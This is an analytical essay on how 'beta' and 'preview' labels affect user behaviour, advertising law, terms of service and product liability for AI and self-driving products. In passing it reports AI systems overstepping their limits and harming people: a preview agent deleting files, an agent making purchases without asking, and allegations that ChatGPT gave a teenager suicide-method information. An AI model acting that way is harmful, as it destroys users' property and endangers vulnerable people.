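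Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Of these, 82% had the FSD beta, and the rest had only Autopilot, Tesla's older system for highways. Drivers said they watched the beta constantly and found it tiring. One took over from it 43 times on an 11-mile round trip, and others compared using it to babysitting.

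The same drivers were much more relaxed with Autopilot. In the interviews, 46 people described failing to watch the road with Autopilot on, and one claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up. The researchers recorded no such lapses with the beta. Twenty-one people described driving hands-free with Autopilot, compared with two with the beta. Some of the 21 hung weights on the steering wheel to fool its sensor.

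Some drivers repeated the warning in Tesla's email almost word for word, but they said they stayed alert mostly because the car often made mistakes. Tesla's owner's manuals also described Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, as a beta feature, but drivers still took their eyes off the road.

Experience with a system's errors may therefore change users' behaviour more than a label does. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used a diagram-drawing AI that was made to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. However, users can learn this way only from errors they can see. A driver notices when the car swerves, but a chatbot user may miss an invented fact because it looks just like a true one. Drivers may also become less attentive as a system improves, even if its rare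 remaining mistakes could kill someone.

The interviews are limited evidence about ordinary users. Tesla had chosen many of the beta drivers for their high safety scores, and the researchers found participants through online communities, many of them for Tesla fans. Of the participants, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. They had used Autopilot for 27 months on average but the beta for only eight, so some may not have had time to grow complacent.

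The rest of a product's name can also weaken the caution conveyed by the word "beta". In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, asked roughly 2,000 drivers about driver-assistance systems identified only by name. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. "Full Self-Driving Beta" similarly suggests a high degree of automation, with only the word "Beta" as a caveat.

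### Who joins a preview

A beta may attract people who want to see it fail. Nine of the drivers said they chose routes to test the system. One used an app to pick random addresses around town, then drove between them looking for situations the car couldn't handle. This testing may well help Tesla improve the system, but it also exposes pedestrians and other drivers, whom Tesla had not warned, to more of the system's mistakes.

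Restricted access can also make an unfinished product look desirable. Tesla gave early access to presidents of owners' clubs as well as to safe drivers, and OpenAI first offered its Operator agent only to people paying $200 a month. Users might treat such access as a reward and forget that they are testing something. This is plausible, but no experiment seems to have measured it.

Users may also excuse a preview's errors or blame themselves for them. Some participants in the health experiment did this even without a preview label, and one attributed a chatbot's wrong assumptions to the user "not telling the AI ahead of time". The photographer who lost his files to Google's Antigravity preview also accepted part of the blame. Jurors might divide the blame differently, and researchers have studied this using mock jurors.

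### How far the findings carry over

The experiments on general warnings probably overstate how much a preview label affects someone already using a chatbot. The explicit banners and risk cards described particular faults and were hard to miss. A preview label is usually vaguer and easier to overlook, and the company's marketing may contradict it. A preview label might stand out more than the familiar "AI can make mistakes" if it appeared only on unusually risky products, but AI companies now use preview labels too routinely for that.

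These experiments don't test how labels affect the decision to use a product, because the researchers gave every participant an AI or its advice. Preview labels may affect that decision most, at least for businesses. Gmail's beta label, for example, put off some business customers. A business can often wait for general availability, but someone who wants help from a free chatbot this evening has much less reason to wait.

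## Preview labels and deceptive advertising

A company accused of misleading advertising can cite its preview label, even if the label barely changes how people use the product. The company can argue that nobody who knew the product was a beta could have expected it to work like a finished one. US law leaves some room for this argument, but the people who saw the advertisement must also have seen the label, and the label must have told them what the advertisement left out. Preview labels often fail to meet one of these conditions.

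### How US law judges an advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

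The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message that reasonable consumers take from it. An advertisement can therefore be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a video shows a chatbot drafting a perfect contract, while small print at the bottom calls the product experimental. A shop owner who watches it once may believe that she can trust the chatbot with her contracts, and the FTC would judge the video by that belief.

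Materiality is usually easy to show when a company advertises what its product can do or how safe it is. Omitting a preview label could be material too. Gmail's beta label deterred some businesses, so a company that sells a beta without saying so may be leaving out something that would have changed a customer's decision.

The FTC's 2013 guide for online advertisers, *.com Disclosures*, states that for a qualification to count, the company should put it close to the claim, make it easy to notice and use words the audience understands. Under the guide, a qualification can narrow a claim but can't make a false one true. For example, adding "(beta, federal taxes only)" to "answers tax questions" narrows the claim, but "never gets your taxes wrong" is still false with "(beta)" after it, even if the label is prominent.

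A company could print "beta" in large type beside its claim and still not disclose enough, because a buyer can't learn from the word what will go wrong. In advertising disputes, each side often commissions a survey in which people watch the advertisement and report what they understood it to claim. Showing the advertisement with and without the label would reveal how much the label changes their understanding.

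Companies also need evidence for factual claims before they make them. The FTC applied this rule to DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and in 2025 the agency finalised an order that included a payment of $193,000. A preview label could hurt a company in such a case, because a company that says it is still finding out how well its product works will struggle to show that it already had evidence for its claims.

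### Siri's beta and Apple's commercials

Apple introduced Siri on 4 October 2011 as the headline feature of the iPhone 4S. According to the first ruling in *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Apple's press release mentioned that Siri would be available in beta. At the launch event, a presenter admitted that users couldn't ask Siri everything and that it was "not perfect". Another Apple representative then explained that "beta" meant Apple would "add more languages over time", along with more services.

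Under Apple's definition, a beta is a product that will do more later. Someone who heard that definition would not learn that Siri might misunderstand a simple request today. The presenter gave a better warning by saying that Siri was not perfect, but that remark was not part of the definition.

Seven of the ten television commercials Apple used for the phone were entirely about Siri, and the Siri commercials did not mention that it was in beta. In one, a guitarist asks Siri how to play various songs and immediately gets the right music. The commercials ended with the disclaimer "sequences shortened", which is about time, not accuracy.

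Four buyers sued on behalf of everyone in the United States who had bought the phone for their own use. One of them, Daniel Balassone, asked Siri how to play an A chord, and it offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart?" A Huffington Post blogger repeated word for word the seven requests made by the guitarist in the ad and got the advertised response to only two of them on the first try. The buyers said they had paid extra for Siri. The phone started at $199, compared with $99 for the previous model.

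Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that it had disclosed that Siri was a beta. It relied on *Freeman v. Time*, a 1995 decision about a sweepstakes mailing that stated the conditions for winning right next to the promise of a prize. In July 2013 Judge Claudia Wilken rejected the comparison. Apple's website sometimes had an orange beta label next to Siri's name, but the notice was often in much smaller type at the bottom of the page, and some pages had no notice. Wilken held that the notices did not justify dismissal at that stage, but Apple could rely on them later, once both sides had presented evidence.

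She dismissed the complaint anyway because it did not specify what Apple had led the buyers to believe about Siri's performance, or how far Siri fell short of it. She let them try again and told them which parts of Apple's marketing could support a claim. Apple's demonstrations of particular tasks were specific enough, but words such as "amazing" were puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable consumer would rely on it.

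The buyers then argued that Apple had led them to expect Siri to work "on a consistent basis". Wilken had already asked them at a hearing whether working 90% of the time would be enough, or 50%, but they never gave a figure. In February 2014 she dismissed the case for good in a second ruling, *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2014). She added that if the buyers meant Siri should be nearly perfect, no reasonable consumer would have expected that, because Apple had never promised that Siri would work without fail and people understand that commercials rarely show a product failing.

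Wilken also objected that Apple would struggle to defend itself against a complaint about the "overall impact" of its advertising. This reasoning makes the net impression test much less useful to private buyers. In federal court, anyone alleging fraud has to identify the misleading statements and explain why each was false, and Wilken applied that rule to all the buyers' consumer protection claims. The FTC, however, can base its case on an advertisement's overall message.

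The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2016) by two votes to one, in an unpublished decision that doesn't bind later courts. The majority agreed that the buyers had never defined the consistency they expected. The third judge, Barry Silverman, thought this was "baloney". He pointed out that no refrigerator commercial promises that the appliance will *consistently* keep food cold, but any reasonable viewer would assume it will. He acknowledged that Apple might later prove that an occasional mistake was acceptable, but he wanted the case to continue.

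Silverman has the better argument about the guitar commercial, since a viewer could reasonably expect the phone to handle the requests Apple chose to show. The majority's view is easier to defend for open-ended questions, because people can't expect an assistant to know everything.

The litigation gives preview labels very little support. Only the 2013 ruling dealt with the label, and Apple lost on that point. The court ruled that a beta notice on some web pages does not automatically defeat a complaint about commercials that omit it. Apple won the later rulings on grounds that did not involve the label and would also have protected a finished product. No judge or jury decided whether buyers had understood the notices, or whether including the word "beta" in the commercials would have been enough.

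The answer might also have differed from buyer to buyer. Balassone said that he had relied on a commercial and on the launch event, where Apple mentioned the beta several times. The label would have been a stronger defence against him than against someone who had only seen the commercial.

Buyers of AI products may find it easier to answer Wilken's question about how often a product works, because companies now publish test results, as OpenAI did for its Operator agent. A customer could cite those results in a complaint, but would still have to show that the advertising promised better results.

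### Tesla's product names

California's case against Tesla involved a much more specific promise. From May 2021, Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", mainly on its website, and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla made these claims or when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled on the case. The DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted an administrative law judge's finding that both names were misleading and broke state law.

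Tesla's website told buyers that the features required active driver supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued in its accusations that this disclaimer contradicted the product names and did not cure the violation. The judge found the marketing misleading despite the disclaimer. That result fits the FTC's rule about false claims. The advertisement described a car that requires no action from the driver, so a disclaimer saying that the car needs constant supervision contradicted that claim and could not simply narrow it.

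The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV instead put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla stopped using that name in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 2026). Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

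Both the new name and "Full Self-Driving Beta" include a qualification that a buyer can hardly miss. But unlike "beta", which indicates only that the product is unfinished, "supervised" indicates that drivers have to watch the road. The DMV accepted that Tesla had changed the name to make clear that a driver must supervise. A short label can apparently satisfy a regulator if it describes the relevant limitation.

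The DMV's decision concerned Tesla's advertising. It did not rule on the word "beta" or on who should pay after a crash. The DMV had power over Tesla because it licenses carmakers and dealers. Its threat to stop Tesla from selling cars in California for a month was probably more persuasive than a few refunds would have been.

### Apple Intelligence

In 2024 Apple advertised the iPhone 16 with Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that was to include a more personal Siri able to use information from a person's messages and emails. In March 2025 Apple said this version of Siri would take longer than expected and withdrew a commercial showing it. Buyers sued in federal court in California that month, arguing that Apple had sold them phones by advertising features that did not exist.

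Apple had labelled Apple Intelligence a beta, but the label is a weak answer to this complaint. Buyers of a beta expect faults, but they still expect to receive the product. The new suit also avoids the problem that defeated the earlier Siri buyers, who had to say how often Siri should work. Showing that a feature is missing doesn't require such a figure.

In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, considered Apple's use of the words "available now" above a list of Apple Intelligence features on a web page. Some of those features had not been ready when the iPhone 16 went on sale. Apple pointed to its footnotes and small print, but the division found them neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim. Wilken had made the same objection to many of the beta notices in 2013. The division's recommendations are voluntary, and Apple agreed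 to follow the decision although it disagreed with part of it.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can also bring deception cases, and in 2026 several sued OpenAI. Florida sued first, on 1 June. Less than two weeks later, a coalition of attorneys general was investigating the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously. Eight more states sued in October, and California followed in November.

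The Florida Attorney General's Office's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) never mentions that ChatGPT began as a research preview. The label would do little to help OpenAI anyway, since most of the advertising and deaths that Florida describes date from 2025 and 2026, well after ChatGPT seems to have stopped carrying it.

Florida accuses OpenAI of two main kinds of false advertising, one of which concerns reliability. OpenAI's commercials show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and its social media posts present ChatGPT as a way to manage health care. Chief executive Sam Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements fail to disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information, and cites a study in which chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of their answers about the news.

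OpenAI told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and described safety as core to its mission. Florida alleges that the company knew ChatGPT could encourage self-harm and violence, and that it falsely implied it had tested ChatGPT adequately. According to the state, OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch a day before Google released a competing model.

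If the Florida court reasoned as Wilken did, OpenAI would have a fairly good defence of its farming commercial. It could argue that viewers know an ad showing ChatGPT succeed at a task doesn't promise that it always will. Altman's line about experts might count as puffery. The statement about teenagers is harder to defend, because it makes a factual claim about a particular group and gives parents a reason to let their children use the product. Florida sued in its own state court, so the federal pleading rule that hindered the Siri buyers does not apply.

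OpenAI could also point to the notice under the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Florida complains about missing disclosures only in the advertisements, so its claim is consistent with the existence of that notice. But someone who sees the notice has already responded to the advertising. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, a company may break the law by attracting customers with a deceptive first contact, even if they learn the truth before they buy. A general notice about mistakes would also hardly prepare a parent for the danger Florida stresses most, which is that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence.

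Florida twice uses OpenAI's own candid statements against it. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida cites this as proof that the company had known about the danger for years. It also quotes a 2025 interview in which Altman said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by "deploying them to the world" while the stakes are relatively low. Altman was defending iterative deployment, the reasoning behind many research previews. Florida treats the remark as evidence that OpenAI put its users at risk on purpose.

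A company that calls a product experimental runs the same risk. The label shows that the company expected problems, and if it never told users which ones, an attorney general can argue that it withheld the important part. Saying nothing about a known danger would be worse, both legally and morally. Companies are safer if they put the specific warning where customers will see it, including in the advertising.

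A preview label would help OpenAI even less against some of Florida's other claims. The state also accuses OpenAI of unfair practices, which can be illegal without any false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A good warning might help some users avoid an injury, but Florida says that "innocent bystanders" could not avoid the harm either, and its examples include people killed by ChatGPT users. Florida separately alleges public nuisance, meaning conduct that damages a community's health or safety. That claim can succeed even if nobody in the community saw an advertisement or a label.

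The October suits are similar. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They say the company made ChatGPT look safe partly through the app's age rating, which presents it as suitable from 12 or 13. An age rating is about as short as a preview label, and the states evidently think parents draw conclusions from it.

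OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California's attorney general has since accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI can still contest all of these allegations in court.

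Unlike the other October plaintiffs, Iowa has made a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In their complaints, the states cite the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as part of a wider concern about agents that commit computer crimes. A company accused of misleading customers can argue that it told them the product was a test, but that argument does not help when the state objects to the test itself.

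## Terms of service for beta and preview products

A preview label has its most definite effect in a contract. In advertising, its effect depends on what consumers understand by "beta", but a company can state in its terms of service what it won't pay for. AI companies do this for previews. They also disclaim a great deal for their finished products, so the label often removes fewer customer protections than the preview terms suggest.

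### What changes for a preview

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, offer all alpha, beta, preview and early access services as is. For these services, OpenAI does not promise freedom from errors or that customers' content will be safe from loss or damage, and it does not indemnify customers if somebody else sues them.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, in an undated archived version, also cap the company's liability to a business customer for a beta or preview at $1,000, or at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months if those are lower. Google Cloud has a similar cap of $25,000, or the contract's ordinary cap if that is lower. Any exceptions in Google's main contract for fraud, or for death or injury through negligence, still apply.

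Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* also bar customers from using a preview commercially or in production, or showing its output to outsiders, without written permission. But Google exempts paid previews and a long list of named models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through its main AI platform. Google seems to have lifted these restrictions for the models that businesses most want to use.

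Microsoft's strictest terms apply to its early access previews on Azure. Microsoft bans customers from using them in production or to process personal data, and it withdraws its commitment to defend customers against copyright claims over their AI output. More generally, an undated copy of its cloud agreement excludes previews from the service level agreement and all limited warranties, which are Microsoft's promises about how a product will perform.

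xAI has renamed its contracting company, so SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* now cover businesses that use its chatbot Grok. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes in companies' terms, the version of 14 August 2026 has customers agree that beta products come "as is" and may corrupt or lose data. That is a disclaimer, but it is also a fairly useful warning, because it tells customers to make a backup.

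The table compares the preview terms of the other four companies for business customers.

| Provider and date | Indemnity | Special liability cap | Production use | Customer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 13 November 2026 | None | None in the beta clause | No ban in the beta clause | No promise against loss or damage |
| Anthropic, undated | None | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower | "Not suitable" | No special rule in the beta clause |
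| Google Cloud, after 29 May 2026 | None | $25,000 or the contract's cap, whichever is lower | Banned for generative AI previews, with many exceptions | No data-processing terms by default |
| Microsoft (Azure early access), November 2026 | No copyright commitment | None in the preview terms | Banned unless documentation allows it | No personal data |

### What the companies disclaim anyway

Finished products also come as-is. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaim all implied warranties, which are promises about quality that the law otherwise adds to a sale. They cap each side's liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. Disputes go to arbitration, without a jury or a class action.

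When an Anthropic product is a beta, only the size of the cap on a customer's claim changes, which matters mostly to large customers. The maximum claim would fall from $60,000 to $1,000 for a firm that paid $60,000 over the past year, but would stay at $600 for a firm that paid $600.

Losing the indemnity also matters little outside intellectual property claims. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers only against claims that its service or output infringes intellectual property, and the output indemnities in OpenAI's service terms have the same focus. A business that uses a preview to make advertising images therefore gives up valuable protection. If a preview agent wipes a client's files, however, the business would not have had an indemnity for that claim even with the finished product.

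OpenAI and Microsoft assign responsibility for agents to their customers whether or not the agent is a preview. OpenAI tells users of its agentic features that they are responsible for the agents' actions and purchases and must supervise the agents appropriately. Microsoft's *Product Terms* (1 May 2026) make customers solely responsible for any agent they build with its AI services. Customers who use an online service where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone must also cover Microsoft's costs from any resulting claim, even one alleging that Microsoft was negligent. That obligation has no cap, applies whether or not the service is labeled a preview, and shifts more responsibility than anything in the beta clauses.

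The rules on data sometimes change with the label. An older, undated version of OpenAI's *Service Terms* let the company use content from beta services to improve its products, but the November 2026 beta clause no longer includes that right. For previews of generative AI on Azure, Microsoft may store customers' data to look for abuse, and employees may review whatever its automated systems flag. Google's default is probably the most serious for a business, because Google Cloud's data-processing terms do not cover previews unless Google says they do. European privacy law requires a contract with any supplier that processes personal data on a company's behalf, so a firm that puts customer records into such a preview could break the law even if the product works perfectly.

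On 29 May 2026, Google Cloud clarified that using a preview component inside a generally available service does not cancel Google's unrelated commitments for that service. This protects a customer whose storage fails for reasons unrelated to the preview model attached to it. If the model deletes the stored files, Google and the customer could easily disagree about which commitments are unrelated.

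Which terms apply may depend on the customer's subscription. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to its agents Claude Code and Cowork when people use them through individual plans, even expensive ones. A freelance designer on such a plan would therefore be subject to the consumer terms, not the $1,000 cap for business customers.

### Did the customer agree?

A company can rely on its terms only if it can show that the customer accepted them. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individuals accept the terms by using its services. Microsoft (2025) treats creating an account, using a service, or continuing to use it after notice of a change as acceptance. American courts look at what the user saw and did to decide whether they accepted the terms, rather than relying on the company's word alone.

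In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms against people who had downloaded a free program, because the link to the terms was further down the page than the download button. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), another appeals court required reasonably conspicuous notice and a clear act of agreement, and found that tiny grey text above a large button was not enough. A box that the user must tick beside a visible link to the terms is usually enough.

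A user may have accepted a company's general terms years before it launched a preview, and the beta clause may be in a separate document that those terms mention. Courts usually hold a business customer to documents that its contract incorporates. A consumer has a stronger argument that the company never drew the clause to his attention, particularly if it switched on the preview inside an app he already used. The company could largely solve this problem by showing a short notice when he first opens the feature.

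### When American law overrides the terms

A court can refuse to enforce a term that it finds unconscionable, or grossly unfair. California courts require both an unfair bargaining process and an unfairly one-sided term, but the stronger the evidence of one, the less they need of the other. A preview label may help the AI company, because a business customer that chose a free preview over a finished alternative, and tested it first, will struggle to show that the bargain was unfair. Someone who pays $200 a month for a preview and can't negotiate the terms has a better case.

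The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, lets a seller exclude the implied warranty of merchantability by naming it. This warranty is roughly a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A written exclusion must be conspicuous. Phrases such as "as is" and "with all faults" can exclude all implied warranties because buyers commonly understand what they mean. The word "beta" probably can't do this alone because it only tells a buyer to expect bugs.

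A disclaimer also generally does not cancel an express promise that conflicts with it. If a company tells buyers that its agent always asks before deleting a file, it has probably made an express promise, and calling the agent a preview would not clearly withdraw that promise.

The Code lets a seller exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a product's failure, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. Courts presume that an exclusion is unconscionable if it covers personal injury from consumer goods, but not if it covers commercial losses. These rules are for goods. Courts have often applied them to packaged software but are less likely to apply them to a service that runs on the company's own computers, such as a hosted chatbot. There, a court would more likely apply general contract law, though it might borrow the Code's reasoning.

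California's rules matter especially because many AI companies are based there and Anthropic chooses California law for business customers outside Europe. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for fraud, willful injury or violations of law. For a long time it was unclear whether a company could get around the section by limiting damages for willful injury instead of excluding them.

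The California Supreme Court settled this in April 2025 in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*. New England Country Foods sold the grocery chain Trader Joe's a barbecue sauce that VanLaw manufactured. New England alleged that VanLaw offered to copy the sauce and sell it directly to the chain, which then ended its business with New England. The companies' contract ruled out damages for lost profits. The court held that section 1668 also invalidates clauses that merely limit damages for willful injury. But parties can still limit what they owe for breaking a contract, as long as they have not also violated an independent legal duty.

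This ruling restricts the beta caps, but probably not in most accidents. A company that deliberately destroyed a customer's data could not rely on a $1,000 limit. The limit would probably still apply if a company released an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong folder, even if it knew how often this happens, because knowing that a product will sometimes fail is not the same as intending to injure a particular customer. A court might decide otherwise if the company knew that serious damage was nearly certain.

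Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, worse than an ordinary mistake but short of willful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a release. The California Supreme Court held that such a release generally can't cover gross negligence. Evidence that a company skipped a basic test before launching a preview could therefore matter more than the wording of its beta clause. For ordinary negligence, the liability cap will probably hold against a business customer.

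### Consumer law in Europe and Britain

European consumers have much stronger protection against a vague label. Under the EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive, digital products must meet the standards a consumer can reasonably expect, as well as whatever the contract promises. A company can fall below what consumers can reasonably expect only if it tells the consumer about the particular shortfall when the contract is made and the consumer expressly accepts it, separately from the general terms of service.

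Suppose an agent may delete files without asking and cannot restore them. A box that the user must tick, reading "I understand that this agent may permanently delete files without asking", could satisfy the rule. "I understand that this is a beta" very probably could not, because it names no particular shortfall. The directive forces a company to turn its preview label into a specific warning, which research on users' behaviour also recommends.

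The directive covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data, as well as those that charge money. Its remedies are modest: consumers can ask the company to fix the product, reduce the price or end the contract. A price reduction does little for someone who loses stored photographs to a free preview, and the directive leaves compensation for that kind of loss to each country.

Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content that consumers pay for to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The quality rule doesn't cover a fault that the company specifically points out to the consumer before the contract is made, and the consumer doesn't have to tick a separate box to accept it. The company can't otherwise use its contract to avoid these standards.

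Another part of the Act covers lost files. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented this, the company must repair the damage or pay compensation. This applies even to free products, and any clause limiting this duty must be fair. A company could argue that an agent running on its own servers is a service rather than digital content, but it must also perform paid services with reasonable care. It can never exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence.

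### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has relied on its terms in a lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Raine, from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August.

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations. The parents claim, under both strict product liability and negligence, that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. They also sue under California's unfair competition law, for wrongful death, and on behalf of Adam's estate. In October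 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer the following month. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also cited a clause in which users accept that they use the service at their own risk.

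That clause faces serious obstacles. In California, a minor can generally cancel a contract, and if the minor dies, the heirs or estate can do so. Adam's parents also have their own wrongful death claim, although courts sometimes let a valid release signed by the deceased defeat such a claim. The amended complaint also makes section 1668 more likely to apply, because under that section a contract can't excuse a willful injury. The rules against self-harm and evading safeguards may help OpenAI more, as evidence about how Adam used the product. But the parents can reply that OpenAI had noticed what he was doing and kept serving him.

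None of this depends on a preview label, which ChatGPT had apparently lost before Adam began using it. When OpenAI filed its answer, no court had decided whether the terms applied. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that lawsuits against AI companies were "in discovery and headed toward juries" by October 2026.

### Proposals to void the terms

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for harm those systems cause. It would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive people's rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

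The case for such a rule is strongest for consumers, who can't negotiate and rarely read the terms, and weaker for large businesses, which can test a preview, insure against its failures or wait for the finished version. If every cap were void, companies might reasonably offer fewer early versions or charge more for them. The word "unreasonably" would let judges uphold some caps between businesses, and a company would no doubt argue that a low cap is reasonable for a preview. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further and bans contractual exclusions of the liability it creates.

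### A preview agent destroys $50,000 of data

Suppose an architecture firm has paid Anthropic $30,000 over the past year and uses one of its preview agents to organise project files. The agent deletes drawings that cost $50,000 to recreate. Under the beta clause, the firm can recover at most $1,000. For a finished product, the cap would have been $30,000, so the label appears to cost the firm up to $29,000.

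The difference could be zero, because Anthropic also excludes damages for lost data from its finished products. The firm could argue that the cost of recreating the drawings is a direct loss, which the exclusion doesn't cover, but that argument might fail. A Google Cloud customer with an ordinary cap of $30,000 would do better, since its cap would fall only to $25,000 for a preview. In either case, the customer could recover more than the cap if it proved gross negligence or willful injury.

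Now suppose the files belong to a consumer who has paid OpenAI $20 a month for the past year. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, so her limit would be $240. The same limit applied to previews and finished products, so the preview label would not reduce the amount she could recover. An American court might find the limit unconscionable. In Britain, she could claim compensation for the deleted files if reasonable care would have prevented the loss, and OpenAI would have to show that any clause limiting her claim was fair.

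The third victim is a bookkeeper's client who has never used the agent. The bookkeeper runs it on her computer, and it deletes his records from a folder they share. He didn't accept the AI company's terms, so neither the cap nor the arbitration clause binds him. He can sue the bookkeeper, the AI company or both for the full $50,000. He still has to prove his case, and a court may treat lost data as a purely financial loss, for which negligence law often gives no compensation.

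If the client recovers the whole sum from the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper can try to recover it from the AI company. Under Anthropic's beta clause, she would get back at most $1,000.

Her position could be even worse if the client sues Anthropic instead. Business customers must cover Anthropic's costs when a claim arises from use that violates its service-specific terms, and the liability cap doesn't apply to that obligation. Anthropic could argue that she violated those terms by doing client work with a product it had called unsuitable for production. She could reply that "not suitable" only describes the product, and that Anthropic should have explicitly banned such use if it wanted to prevent it.

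## Product defects and the limits of a warning

A liability cap can't bind someone who never accepted the terms of service. Under product liability law, anyone injured by a defective product can in principle sue its maker, even without a contract. A preview label can therefore protect the company from such a suit only by making the product less defective under the law.

American product liability is mostly state law made by judges. Many judges draw on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement has legal force only where a court adopts it. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) sets out the three kinds of defect in the newest version: manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings.

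A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. Warning on a label that the product may have bugs would not be a defence. But this category fits software poorly. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without asking, for example, a court would more likely see a design flaw than a manufacturing defect, because every copy of Operator had the same weakness. Someone could still argue that Operator departed from its design, since OpenAI meant it to ask.

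### What ordinary consumers expect

Courts have two main tests for a design defect. A preview label is most likely to help a company under the older one, the consumer expectations test, which treats a design as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The 1965 Restatement's version of the test, given in an NYU Law course outline, assumes a consumer with "ordinary knowledge common to the community". If the community knows that betas fail, the company can argue that a failing beta is no more dangerous than people expect.

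This argument works better for small faults than for serious injuries. People who install a beta expect it to crash, but few expect it to wipe a drive or encourage a suicide. The test also depends on what people generally know, so a notice that one user read matters little. Advertising can raise the expectations that a label lowers. Most states also let injured bystanders sue, and a pedestrian has no reason to expect a car to be less safe because its software is in beta.

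The test is also somewhat circular. If every AI company called every product a beta, consumers would expect less and the law would protect them less, without any product becoming safer.

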